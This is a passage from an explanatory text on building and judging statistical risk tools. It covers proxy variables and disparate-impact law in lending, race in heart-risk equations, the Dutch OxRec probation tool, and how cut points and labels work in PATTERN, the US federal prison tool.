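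The rule also covers proxy variables, which are permitted variables that carry much of the information in an excluded one. Lenders may not use a proxy with the intention of helping or harming a protected group. A lender breaks the rule if a manager picks certain postcodes to keep Black applicants out, but probably doesn't if software picks the same postcodes because they predict missed payments, even if both methods reject the same people.

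### The retreat from disparate impact

Until July 2026, the second lender could also have faced a disparate-impact claim under federal credit rules. People can bring such a claim against a neutral policy that disproportionately harms a protected group without a legitimate justification, and they don't have to prove a motive. These claims are especially strong against statistical tools because of model multiplicity. If two models predict missed payments equally well and one turns down far fewer Black applicants, the lender will struggle to justify using the other.

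The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed this test from the credit rules. The bureau argues that the Act never mentions effects, unlike other laws under which the US Supreme Court has allowed claims based on effects. Since 1977 the rules had relied on congressional committee reports on amendments to the Act. The Senate committee wrote that courts and agencies were free to look at the effects of a lender's practices as well as the motives. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act allows claims based on effects.

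In October 2026 the civil rights group National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts sued to overturn the changes, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from the lawyers bringing the case. It is the second such lawsuit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

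The credit rule is part of a wider policy. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. In December 2025 the Department of Justice (2025) removed this liability from its regulations under Title VI, a civil rights law that applies to bodies receiving federal money, including many police forces, courts and hospitals. The U.S. Department of Transportation then did the same. The Education Department followed for schools in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). In September a federal judge permanently barred two agencies from enforcing certain Title VI disparate-impact requirements against Louisiana bodies, according to Dickerson's *La. federal judge vacates EPA disparate impact regulations* (2026).

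The change matters a lot under Title VI because a 2001 Supreme Court ruling stopped private individuals from suing over unintended effects under that law. Since then, they have relied on federal agencies to enforce the rules that the agencies are now repealing.

Disparate impact claims are still possible in American law, because the Supreme Court has allowed them under the main employment and housing statutes, and an agency can't repeal a statute. People can still challenge an employer's hiring score or a lender's mortgage score over its effects. A car lender that uses the same variables faces much less risk under federal law, although state law may apply.

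### A heart-risk score without race

In medicine, underestimating a person's risk may do more harm than overestimating it, because a high score can bring a useful drug.

For years, American doctors estimated the risk of heart attack and stroke with the 2013 Pooled Cohort Equations, which had separate versions for Black and white men and women. There was no version for Asian or Hispanic patients, whom doctors usually scored as white. In 2023 the American Heart Association released replacements called PREVENT, based on data from more than six million adults. PREVENT keeps separate equations for men and women but does not use race. Its developers regard race as a social category and a poor measure of biology. They also worried that including it could make the effects of racism and poverty look like natural differences.

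PREVENT gives much lower estimates than the older equations. *Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk Estimates Using the Predicting Risk of Cardiovascular Disease Events Equations* (Anderson, Wilson and Sussman, 2024) compared the two using data from a national health survey. With PREVENT, the average estimated ten-year risk for adults aged 40 to 75 fell from 8.0% to 4.3%, and for Black adults it fell from 10.9% to 5.1%. If doctors switched to PREVENT but kept the existing treatment thresholds, the number of people eligible for statins to prevent a first heart attack or stroke would drop from 45.4 million to 28.3 million.

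In *Projected Changes in Statin and Antihypertensive Therapy Eligibility With the AHA PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations*, Diao, Shi and colleagues (2024) also counted people already taking statins, and estimated that 14.3 million fewer adults would receive statins or a recommendation to take them. Together with a smaller drop in blood pressure treatment, this could lead to 107,000 more heart attacks and strokes over ten years. The changes would affect a larger share of Black adults than of white adults.

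The average estimate fell by 46% overall and by 53% for Black adults, so most of the fall is common to all groups. This shared fall comes largely from newer data, because the older equations overestimated risk for many people. Dropping race may explain some of the extra fall for Black adults, but the two models differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show how much.

In *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2023) argue against leaving race out. In their analysis, patients of every race do better when doctors take account of race along with everything else they know. In a hypothetical group of 500 patients with the same test results, 100 are Black and have a true risk of 9%, and 400 are white and have a true risk of 6%. A calculator without race gives all 500 a risk of 6.6%. If doctors offer a statin at 7.5%, nobody gets one, and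 the 100 Black patients miss a treatment that their true risk warrants.

This argument is hard to answer if the doctor's only aim is the patient's health and the predictions are right. But it doesn't show how large the loss is in practice. PREVENT includes kidney function, which the older equations did not, and doctors can add an index of deprivation based on the patient's postcode. If such variables explain most of the difference between groups, patients lose little when race is dropped. A developer can test this by checking calibration among Black patients. If the calculator predicts that 6.6% will fall ill and 9% do, Manski and colleagues' objection applies in full. Patients may also be harmed in ways that the basic model leaves out, for example by losing trust in a doctor who uses their race to decide on treatment.

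The 2025 American guideline on high blood pressure uses PREVENT, which leaves out race, to help decide who needs drugs, and the 2026 American cholesterol guideline adopted it with lower thresholds for statins. The estimates of lost eligibility assumed the old thresholds, so they no longer match the guidance. In Britain, NICE recommends QRISK3, which still uses ethnicity.

### Deleting race without deleting its information

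A formula still contains some information about race after a developer removes race from it, because other variables correlate with race. When the developer refits the model, those variables take over part of the weight that race had.

Say the county has 500 people from group A and 500 from group B. In group A, 100 people moved house in the past year, and in group B 400 did. People in group A who stayed put have a 10% chance of missing a hearing. Moving adds 10 percentage points, and so does belonging to group B. The table shows the score each kind of person gets under five methods. The last column gives the average distance between a person's score and the actual rate for people like them.

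| Method | A, stayed | A, moved | B, stayed | B, moved | Gap between group averages | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use group | 10% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 16 points | 0 |
| Delete group and refit | 12% | 28% | 12% | 28% | 9.6 points | 3.2 points |
| Fit with group, then score everyone as average | 15% | 25% | 15% | 25% | 6 points | 5 points |
| Adjust moving for group | 18% | 28% | 12% | 22% | 0 | 8 points |
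| Delete group and moving | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0 | 8 points |

Deleting the group variable is the most common approach. Without it, the model adds 16 points for moving, although moving itself adds only 10 to the risk. The other six points arise because people who move mostly belong to group B. A member of group A who moves also gets a higher score, 28% instead of 20%.

Pope and Sydnor (2011) propose the third method in *Implementing Anti-Discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*. The developer includes group membership when fitting the weights, so moving gets its correct weight of 10 points. The tool then scores everybody as if they had the average group membership, here half A and half B, which adds 5 points to every score. Two people with the same record get the same score, and moving no longer stands in for group. The groups' average scores still differ by 6 points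 because members of group B move more often. This method produces a larger average error than deleting the variable, and the developer needs to know the group of everyone in the old files.

Adjusting the variable goes further by comparing each person with their own group, so moving counts for more in group A, where it is unusual. This makes the groups' average scores equal, and the tool still distinguishes people who moved from people who stayed. But the tool has to know a person's group to score them, and two people who both moved get different scores, 28% and 22%, if they are in different groups. In the United States, a public agency that did this by race would invite an equal protection challenge, and a lender would break the credit rules.

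Deleting the proxy along with group membership avoids that problem, but in this example it leaves the tool with no variables. A real tool would have others, but several of them would probably correlate with race as well. A developer who removed every correlated variable would have to remove criminal records too.

The errors in the table are also measured against the records, which may be wrong. If judges issue warrants more readily when someone from group B is late, some of group B's extra 10 points is label bias, and a method that departs from the recorded rates may be closer to the true ones.

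A reviewer can use two calculations to measure how far a tool's variables stand in for race. The first is to try to predict race from the tool's other variables, as Isley and colleagues did with gender in their admissions data. A high AUC means that those variables still contain information about race, though it doesn't show that the tool uses it. The second is to fit the model with and without race and compare the weights. If the weight for moving rises from 10 points to 16 when race is left out, the extra 6 points reflect its role as a proxy for race. Both calculations need data on race, or good estimates of it.

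### European law and the OxRec probation tool

European law gives less weight to accuracy than the Wisconsin court did. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that let insurers use statistics to charge men and women different prices, and insurers had to stop in December 2012. EU equality law also covers indirect discrimination, in which a neutral criterion puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Whoever uses the criterion must show that it serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. This requirement is close to the disparate-impact test that American agencies are abandoning.

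The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats data on ethnic origin and health as a special category, which organisations may process only on listed grounds, while sex and age are ordinary personal data. The restriction on ethnic data protects privacy but makes it harder to test a tool for racial disparities. The EU's AI Act partly addresses this by allowing developers, under strict conditions, to use special category data to find and correct bias.

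The Dutch probation service has used OxRec since 2018, a formula that uses 13 variables to estimate a person's chance of reoffending within two years. In 2023 and 2024, the service used it about 43,500 times a year. The Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security (2026) concluded in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("risky use of algorithms") that the service was not using the tool responsibly.

OxRec was developed on Swedish prisoners, and the original version scored migration background. The Dutch service removed that variable before using the tool, because scoring ethnicity directly would violate the constitution. It kept the scores for neighbourhood and income. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that the neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling, since some neighbourhoods have many residents with a migration background. The responsible minister replied that the score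 selected people by socio-economic status, not by ethnicity. That reply doesn't address the objection, because an accurate measure of socio-economic status can still stand in for ethnicity.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights classifies both variables as likely proxies for race or nationality. Under its framework, an agency may use such variables only if it can show, among other things, that they substantially improve the tool, that no reasonable alternative exists and that the benefits outweigh the harm. The inspectorate found that the probation service had not met these conditions and that its use of OxRec was therefore prohibited. Nobody had tested how well the tool worked without the two variables. The service had defended the neighbourhood score by saying it changed the estimates by only 0 to 2% on average. That suggests the harm is small, but it also makes it hard to argue that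 the tool needs the variable.

The inspectorate found that the two variables could lead to discrimination and that the service had taken no steps to prevent or measure it in the five years after van Dijck's warning. It did not show that OxRec discriminates in practice, but a legal finding did not require this, because the framework puts the burden of proof on the agency.

Doctors using PREVENT can include a deprivation index based on postcode, an option introduced as part of a move away from race. The Dutch inspectorate objects to a neighbourhood score because it may reintroduce ethnicity. Both positions can be right, because the index may lead a doctor to prescribe a statin, whereas the neighbourhood score may lead to stricter supervision of a defendant.

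The way the service removed migration background is also in dispute. The developers gave everyone 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had one, and did not refit the formula. This is essentially Pope and Sydnor's method. The inspectorate objects that it causes errors in individual predictions and that all the weights should be refitted when a variable is removed.

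The county's table shows that the objection is correct about accuracy, since deleting the variable and refitting gives the smaller error. But refitting would also let the neighbourhood and income scores take on some of the weight of migration background. The inspectorate wants the service both to retrain the tool and to comply with the human rights framework. If the service only retrained it, the tool could become more accurate but rely more heavily on proxies for ethnicity.

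OxRec's software also swapped the formulas for prisoners and for everyone else, used a wrong weight for drug problems, and treated everybody as free of severe mental illness. The inspectorate estimated that these faults, together with the treatment of migration background, put about 21% of cases in the wrong category for general reoffending, usually one that was too low. It calculated this from every possible combination of answers, so the share of real people affected may differ.

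OxRec's legal status depends partly on the staff who use it. The AI Act bans systems that predict crime solely by profiling a person. The inspectorate considers OxRec a "high-risk" system rather than a banned one because a probation officer makes the final assessment. As a high-risk system, it must meet most of the Act's requirements from August 2030. Officers agreed with the tool 78% of the time, and they heard in a training podcast that their own judgement was about as reliable as tossing a coin. The service has since paused OxRec and intends to bring it back after making the improvements.

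## Turning a model into points, cut points and labels

After choosing the variables, the county must convert the fitted weights into points that a clerk can add up, and then convert the points into a label that a judge can act on.

The weights in a logistic regression are logarithms of the odds ratios. For the county's four items they are 1.41 for a recent missed hearing, 0.69 for a pending charge, 0.59 for an earlier conviction and 0.79 for being under 23. Dividing each by 0.69 and rounding gives 2, 1, 1 and 1, the same points as the developer's shortcut. Being under 23 then counts as much as a conviction, although the model gave it a third more weight. Rounding like this often reduces accuracy only slightly. In the Catalan prison data, a model with whole-number points did almost as well as boosting. The cut point usually matters more, because it determines what happens to people.

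### When the chance is high enough to act

A judge with only an estimated chance, p, of a missed hearing will sometimes jail a person needlessly and sometimes release a person who doesn't come back. Call the cost of the first mistake C_FP (for false positive) and the cost of the second C_FN (for false negative). Jailing someone is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Releasing them has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Jail is the less costly choice when

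p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Choosing a cut point only requires judging how many times worse one harm is than the other, so nobody has to put a price on a week in jail. The county's checklist gives chances of 5%, 15%, 25%, 40% and 60% for totals of 0 to 4 points. Three views about how the two harms compare lead to three different policies for the 100 people in its test.

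| A missed hearing, compared with a needless jailing, is | Act when p exceeds | "High risk" starts at | People flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four times as bad | 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.20 | 2 | 40 |
| Equally bad | 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.50 | 4 | 10 |
| Half as bad | 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5) = 0.67 | No total that anyone scored | 0 |

Counting the errors gives the same result. If a missed hearing is four times as bad as a needless flag, the weighted error total is 25 + (4 × 5) = 45 at a cut point of 2, compared with 50 at 3 and 60 at 4. If it is half as bad, the total is 10 when nobody is flagged and 11 at a cut point of 4.

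The formula makes some generous assumptions, including that jail does no harm when the person would have missed court. But that person also loses a job or time with their children. If jail is equally bad for everyone, the judge should compare p × C_FN with the full harm of jail. The threshold then rises from 20% to 25% if a missed hearing is four times as bad as a stay in jail, and from 50% to 100% if the two are equally bad. In the second case, the county should never jail anyone to prevent a missed hearing.

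The formula also holds only if acting always prevents the harm. If a measure works only half the time, and a missed hearing is four times as bad as using the measure needlessly, the threshold rises from 20% to 33%. The predicted probability p must also be accurate, which a good AUC doesn't guarantee.

### What an existing cut point implies

Most agencies never write down a cost ratio, but anyone can estimate one from the cut point they use. If an agency acts at a threshold t, the implied ratio is

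C_FN / C_FP = (1 − t) / t

The county's cut point of 3 flags people with a 40% chance of missing a hearing but not people with a 25% chance, so its threshold is between the two. This implies that a missed hearing is between 1.5 and 3 times as bad as a needless jailing. A county official who thinks it is ten times as bad, or only half as bad, should object to that cut point.

Sometimes the implied ratio is hard to believe. Taken literally, NICE's 10% threshold for a full heart assessment means that failing to assess someone who goes on to have a heart attack is only nine times as bad as a needless appointment, and few patients would agree. A better explanation is that an assessment prevents only some heart attacks and doctors' time is limited, which would make the threshold partly a decision about capacity.

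Developers can also build their judgement about which errors are worse into the model itself, where it is harder to see. Durham police in England did this with HART, the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which helped officers decide whom to offer a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution. It sorted people by whether they were likely to commit a serious offence, a less serious one or none within two years. HART was a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that each vote on a person's category. Its developers thought that underestimating the risk from a dangerous person was worse than overestimating the risk from a harmless one, so they built the model to err towards overestimating risk.

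Suppose a developer counts every past offender four times when fitting a model that has only two categories. A person whose true odds of offending are p / (1 − p) then appears to have odds of 4p / (1 − p), which are better than even once p passes 20%. The model therefore "predicts" an offence for anyone whose true probability is above 20%. A reviewer who looks only for a cut point would find 50%, so the reviewer should also ask how the developer weighted the training cases.

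### Capacity, percentiles and multiples of the base rate

Agencies can also set a cut point by counting the places available and flagging that many people. They can flag a fixed share, as the hospital did with patients above the 97th percentile and Virginia did in looking for the lowest-risk quarter of its nonviolent offenders. Or they can define "high" risk as a multiple of the base rate.

Suppose the county's text messages work better than expected and reduce everyone's chance of missing court by 40%. The base rate falls from 20% to 12%, and the chances for people with totals of 0 to 4 become 3%, 9%, 15%, 24% and 36%.

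| Rule | Cut point before | People flagged | Cut point after | People flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A missed hearing is four times as bad | 2 | 40 | 3 | 20 |
| The jail has ten places | 4 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Flag the top fifth | 3 | 20 | 3 | 20 |
| Flag anyone above 1.5 times the base rate | 3 | 20 | 3 | 20 |

Now that everyone has become more reliable, the county jails fewer people under the cost rule but as many as before under the other three. A cut point set at a multiple of the base rate moves with the average, so it is not the fixed standard of risk it sounds like, and somebody is nearly always labelled "high".

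Capacity is a sensible basis for sharing out help, such as the county's ten phone calls, but a bad one for detention. If the jail added a wing, more defendants would be labelled "high-risk" even though their chance of missing court hadn't changed. Percentile cut points have a similar weakness, but they make workload easy to plan, and an agency that doesn't trust its percentages may reasonably rely on the ranking alone.

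### PATTERN's points

PATTERN, the risk assessment tool for American federal prisons, went through all of these steps in public. Congress required such a tool in the First Step Act of 2018, and three researchers built it for the Justice Department. Two outside reviewers later checked and rebuilt it, and their report, the National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021), explains version 1.3.

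The general scale predicts rearrest, which here includes a return to federal custody, and a second scale predicts an arrest for violence. Each has separate versions for men and women, so there are four scales. The reviewers used boosting to fit them to the records of 150,592 people who left prison between fiscal years 2009 and 2013.

Each weight became a number of points. On the men's general scale, age has a weight of 0.07, which gives 7 points for each step through six age bands, from 0 for men over 60 to 35 for men under 26. Neil, an invented prisoner, is 34, has an untreated drug problem and has completed no courses.

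| Item | General scale | Violence scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aged 30 to 40 | 21 | 12 |
| Criminal history score of 4 to 6 | 16 | 6 |
| High school diploma | −2 | −2 |
| One incident report, more than a year ago | 1 | 1 |
| All other items | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 36 | 17 |

Completing residential drug treatment would lower Neil's general score by 4 points, and completing two or three courses would lower it by 6. The score will fall by 7 points when he turns 41, whatever he does. The National Institute of Justice later calculated that, among men who left prison in fiscal year 2019, ageing accounted for 32% of the average fall in general scores between the first and last assessments, and for 47% of the fall on the violence scale.

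Some items had weights so small that ordinary rounding would have reduced them to zero. Following the original developers' method, the reviewers rounded any weight between 0.001 and 0.005 up to 0.01 to keep the item in the tool. Neil's point on the violence scale for his incident report comes from a weight of 0.001, so it is about ten times what the model supports.

The effect is largest on the women's violence scale. A woman who completes residential drug treatment, eleven courses and two work programmes can take 8 points off her score, whereas the fitted weights would take off about 2. The "Low" level runs from 2 to 11 on that scale, so 8 points can easily change her level. One argument for the extra points is that the Act is supposed to encourage prisoners to take courses, and an item worth no points would not do that. But the extra points reflect a policy about incentives, and they make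 the score's predictions slightly less accurate.

GAO explains that PATTERN has separate models for men and women because risk factors differ between them. A current conviction for a violent offence, for example, adds 5 points to a man's general score but only 1 to a woman's.

The department also changed the tool after public criticism. The first version, from July 2019, scored a person's age at first arrest and whether they had reported to prison voluntarily. Critics thought that both items widened racial disparities, and the department removed them. The AUC of the general scales fell by 0.01, to 0.79 for men and 0.78 for women, and the AUCs of the violence scales did not change. The department altered other items at the same time, so this small loss of accuracy is the combined effect of all the changes, and the effect of removing the two items alone is unknown.

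Clerical mistakes did more damage. In the data used for version 1.2, each day of work in the prison industries counted as a separate completed work programme, and joining a course counted as finishing it. When the reviewers corrected errors like these, 37 of the tool's 60 weights changed, and about 11% of men and 10% of women moved to a different risk level. Staff also added up the points by hand, and for more than 20% of prisoners the level they recorded differed from the one a computer calculated. The Bureau of Prisons, which runs the federal prisons, automated the scoring in 2021.

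### The shares behind PATTERN's cut points

The Act requires four levels: minimum, low, medium and high. The original developers described the boundaries as multiples of the base rate, but the multiples changed between the first version and version 1.2.

| Multiple of the base rate | General, first version | General, version 1.2 | Violence, first version | Violence, version 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
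| Minimum | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Low | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| High | 1.66 | 1.50 | 1.33 | 2.00 |

About 15% of the people in the training data had a new arrest for violence. The standard for "high" on the violence scale therefore rose from a rate of about 20% to about 30%. The share of prisoners at each level seems to have stayed about the same despite this apparently large change in policy. The National Institute of Justice mentions this in a footnote and concludes that the multiples appear to have been chosen to fit the shares.

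If that is right, PATTERN's cut points were in effect percentiles, because adjusting a multiple until it produces the desired share of high-risk prisoners sets a quota. A quota can be defensible, for example if prisons have a limited number of places on courses, but it needs a different justification from a standard of risk.

The reviewers then copied the shares into version 1.3, so that 34% of people in the training data were "high" on the general scale in both versions. Keeping the shares the same changed what some labels meant. Among women, the rate of violent rearrest fell from 23% to 18% at "medium" and rose from 31% to 42% at "high".

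### The 2022 change

In April 2022, before version 1.3 came into use, the Attorney General replaced those cut points on its general scales, as the Department of Justice's *First Step Act Annual Report* (2022) describes. The table shows the men's general scale, with shares and rearrest rates for men released in fiscal years 2016 and 2017.

| Level | Draft range, December 2021 | New range | Share of men, new range | Rearrest rate, new range |
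| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum | −22 to 11 | −22 to 5 | 10.5% | 8.7% |
| Low | 12 to 32 | 6 to 39 | 44.7% | 32.7% |
| Medium | 33 to 44 | 40 to 54 | 23.0% | 62.9% |
| High | 45 to 109 | 55 to 109 | 21.8% | 80.4% |

(The version then in use had different weights and set "low" at 9 to 30.) Neil's score of 36 would have made him medium risk under the draft, but the new range makes him low risk. If his offence is not on the Act's list of exclusions, he can now earn 15 days of credit instead of 10 for every 30 days, or about 180 days a year instead of 120. Because the higher of the two risk levels counts, he also has to be minimum or low on the violence scale, and his 17 points there meet that requirement.

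The label also affects whether Neil can use his credits, because prisoners labelled medium or high risk have to petition the warden before they can apply credits towards leaving early. The name "time credits for programmes" is a little misleading, because GAO found that eligible prisoners earn credits even if they never attend a course, as long as they don't refuse recommended ones or break certain other conditions.

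The Justice Department said it made the change to let more prisoners earn credits, reduce racial and ethnic disparities in the risk levels, and keep protecting the public. On public protection, it pointed to the violence scale, whose cut points it did not change. These are its estimates of the share of men at minimum or low risk on the general scale.

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Native American | Asian |
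| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draft cut points | 55.7% | 31.7% | 51.0% | 21.7% | 70.0% |
| New cut points | 65.2% | 43.1% | 64.4% | 33.8% | 78.9% |

The department emphasised that the number of Black men at the two lower levels would rise by 36% and that of Hispanic men by 26%, both relative increases. The gap between white and Hispanic men nearly disappeared, but the gap between white and Black men only narrowed from 24 percentage points to 22.

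Whether the disparity between white and Black men shrank depends on whether one compares their chances of being at a lower level or at medium or high risk. Under the draft, white men were 1.76 times as likely as Black men to be at a lower level. The department gives the new ratio as 1.42, but the ratio calculated from its own percentages is 1.51. Black men were 1.54 times as likely as white men to be at medium or high risk under the draft, and are 1.64 times as likely under the new cut points. More Black men plainly benefit from the change, but "reduced disparities" is a generous description of it.

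The department acknowledged that new cut points would not correct the scores. Among men released in 2016 and 2017, the general scale overpredicted rearrest by 2% to 3% for Black and Hispanic men relative to white men, and underpredicted it by 14% to 15% for Native American men. Errors of 2% or 3% are much too small to explain the 22-point gap, most of which comes from the items, above all from criminal records. In the 2019 data, 33% of white men and 12% of Black men had the lowest criminal history score.

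The change had a drawback that the department mentioned only indirectly. The share of men at the two lower levels who were rearrested rose from 22% or 23% under the draft cut points to 28.1% under the new ones. For the average to rise that much, about half of the men who moved from medium to low must have been rearrested. By the formula for working backwards from a cut point, the new boundary implies that giving the better rate of credit to a man who will be rearrested is about as bad as withholding it from a man who won't.

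The violence scale is stricter. Its boundary between low and medium risk lies somewhere between a 9% and a 20% chance of an arrest for violence, which implies that failing to flag a man who will be arrested for violence is four to ten times as bad as withholding the credit from a man who won't be. Worrying more about violence is reasonable. But the department didn't derive its cut points this way, and the formula fits only loosely, because withholding credit delays a man's release and may not prevent his next arrest.

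Women gained less from the change. The share of men at the two lower levels rose from 44.0% to 55.2%, while the share of women rose only from 78.3% to 83.2%. In NPR's *Justice Department works to curb racial bias in deciding who's released*, Melissa Hamilton, the legal scholar who defends taking sex into account, objected that women would be less able to benefit from the Act even though they pose a lower risk than men.

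Hamilton is right that men gained more, but women had less room to gain and are still far more likely than men to be at a lower level. The labels also mean roughly the same for both sexes on the general scale, where the rearrest rate at "low" is 35.4% for women and 32.7% for men. A stronger complaint is that the general scale overpredicted Black women's rearrests by 6% to 7% relative to white women. Patricia Richman, who works for federal public defenders, told NPR the change was an important step but the tool needed more aggressive ones.

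### Results since the change

The latest published validation appears to be the National Institute of Justice's, released in August 2024. It applied version 1.3 and the new cut points to 40,293 people who left prison in fiscal year 2019. The AUCs over three years ranged from 0.745 for violence among women to 0.776 for rearrest among women, with the AUCs for men in between.

On the men's general scale, the false positive rate was 29%, compared with 36% under the draft cut points for men released in 2017. The false negative rate was 30%, up from 20%. Raising a cut point would be expected to produce roughly this trade-off, though some of the difference may come from comparing different groups of men. The violence scale also now makes a difference for more men. About 1,600 of the men released in 2019 (4.5%) were minimum or low on the general scale but medium or high on the violence scale. Under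 the draft cut points, this was true of only 1.3% of men released in 2016 and 2017.

The department's forecast of who would qualify was close. At the end of 2024, 53% of men and 83% of women with a PATTERN score were classified as minimum or low risk, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Federal Prisoner Statistics Collected Under the First Step Act, 2025* (2026). PATTERN classified 59% of Black prisoners as medium or high risk, compared with 35% of white prisoners.

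Version 1.3 was still the most recent in January 2026, according to GAO. In its *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023), the National Institute of Justice reports that critics whom the department consulted in 2022 had asked for larger changes, including letting convictions count for less as they age. The Bureau of Prisons has since begun work with the University of California, Berkeley, on a version of the outcome based on reconviction. In September 2026 it announced a new office to oversee time credits but did not mention a new version of the tool (Bureau of Prisons, 2026). The department's duty to report to Congress on the Act each year expired in 2025, and later changes will be harder to follow unless Congress renews it.

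### What "high risk" conveys

These are the three-year results for people released in 2019, by the label they had at their last assessment.

| Label | Men, any rearrest | Women, any rearrest | Men, violent arrest | Women, violent arrest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum | 9.6% | 7.4% | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Low | 31.4% | 33.7% | 10.3% | 7.3% |
| Medium | 58.9% | 55.8% | 21.1% | 17.1% |
| High | 77.5% | 69.7% | 38.7% | 21.4% |

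Arrest rates rise with each higher label, but "high risk" has no fixed meaning. On the general scale, more than three-quarters of the men labelled "high risk" were rearrested. On the violence scale, 61% of the "high-risk" men and 79% of the "high-risk" women were not arrested for violence within three years. A woman labelled "high" for violence was less likely to be arrested for violence than a man labelled "low" on the general scale was to be arrested for anything.

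The figure for women is also unreliable, because it is based on only about 56 people, 12 of whom were arrested for a violent offence. In the 2016 and 2017 data, the rate for the same label was 39.1%. Violence among women leaving prison is so rare that a tool labelling all of them low risk would be right about 95% of the time.

The label can still be true, because "high" can mean high compared with other people. A man rated "high" on the violence scale was twice as likely as the average man to be arrested for a violent offence. A doctor may call a patient "high risk" for a heart attack when the chance is well under 50%, because a heart attack is serious enough to justify an inexpensive precaution. But someone reading "high risk of violence" in a prisoner's file may take it to mean that the man will probably attack somebody. The label combines a chance with a judgement about how much chance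 is too much, and the reader can't separate the two.

"Low" has the opposite problem. Nearly a third of the men with that label on the general scale were rearrested, as were about half of those near the top of the low range. A man who scores 39 gets the same label as a man who scores 6, but a different label from a man who scores 40, whose risk is practically the same as his. Staff who see only the label lose most of the information in the score. A number isn't always clearer. Allegheny County shows its call screeners a score from 1 to 20, and a reader could easily mistake 20 for near certainty.

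Stating the chance is a better remedy if the agency keeps the figure up to date, because a percentage from old records can also be wrong. The figure should come with the event it predicts, the period it covers and the average for comparison. For a man rated "high" on PATTERN's violence scale, the file could say that police arrested 39 of every 100 such men for violence within three years of release, compared with 19 of every 100 men overall.

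The county could do the same for Dana, whose total of 3 makes her "high risk". Six of the ten people in its test with that total came to every hearing, but a judge who reads the label might jail her without learning that. The same form could also include the sentence "Four in ten people with this score miss a hearing, compared with two in ten of everyone released". The judge could then decide whether four in ten is high enough to justify jailing a 21-year-old accused of shoplifting.

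## Testing how much the choices matter

The county's checklist labels Dana "high risk", but the county could have left out her age, treated her missing record differently or put the cut point somewhere else. A reviewer who doubts one of these choices can rebuild the tool with an alternative and see whose label changes. With the original data and some computer time, people who disagree about whether a choice matters can measure its effect.

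### Changing one choice at a time

Suppose the reviewer thinks the county should not score age. The test has four steps.

1. Rebuild the county's tool from its own files, to check that the starting point is right.
2. Remove age and fit the weights again by the same method. Crossing the item off the finished checklist isn't enough, because the other weights depend on it.
3. Score the same people with both versions, using people whose records played no part in fitting either.
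4. Compare accuracy, the error rates in each group, and the number of people whose category changes.

To test how much the choice of outcome matters, the reviewer keeps the same variables and changes the event being predicted, for example from any missed hearing to an absence of more than 30 days. Testing a cut point is easier because it doesn't require a new model.

A reviewer who compares only the AUCs of two versions of a tool can miss a large difference between them. Suppose the county tests the versions with and without age on 1,000 people, 500 from each of two groups, and 100 people in each group miss a hearing. Each version has an AUC of 0.78 and flags 200 people, 120 of them wrongly. With age, the false positive rate is 10% in group A and 20% in group B. Without age, it is 15% in both. Removing age also puts 35 people on the high-risk list and takes 35 others off it.

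Removing one variable at a time can mislead too. If the files record both "ever in jail" and "in jail in the past three years", removing either may change very little, because the other carries nearly the same information. The reviewer should also remove related variables together.

### Running every combination

The effect of one choice can also depend on the others. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) recommend a multiverse analysis, which means building every reasonable version of a tool and recording how fair each one is.

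A small version of this test for Dana combines two ways of treating age, two ways of treating her blank conviction record and three cut points. It assumes the other items keep their points when the county drops age.

| Version | Dana's total | Cut point 2 | Cut point 3 | Cut point 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age counts, blank means "no" | 3 | High | High | Not high |
| Age counts, blank means "yes" | 4 | High | High | High |
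| No age, blank means "no" | 2 | High | Not high | Not high |
| No age, blank means "yes" | 3 | High | High | Not high |

Dana is "high risk" in eight of the 12 versions. The cut point affects her label most, since every version with a cut point of 2 flags her and only one with a cut point of 4 does. Dropping age makes no difference at a cut point of 2. At 3 it changes her label only if a blank means "no", and at 4 only if a blank means "yes". A reviewer who tested age with only one combination of the other choices could easily miss its effect.

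Ten yes-or-no choices give 1,024 versions, few enough for a computer to run them all. A developer could be tempted to publish only the version with the smallest gap between groups, which Simson and colleagues call "fairness hacking". Publishing all the results guards against this but doesn't show which version is right. And if two-thirds of the versions rate Dana as high risk, that doesn't mean Dana has a two-in-three chance of being high risk, because the proportion depends on which versions someone thought reasonable enough to include.

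### What the Allegheny tool predicts

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool suits these tests because the county has published much about how it was built. Pennsylvania law requires an investigation when a caller alleges abuse or severe neglect. For other calls, which may concern lesser neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use, county staff decide whether to investigate, and the tool gives them a score from 1 to 20.

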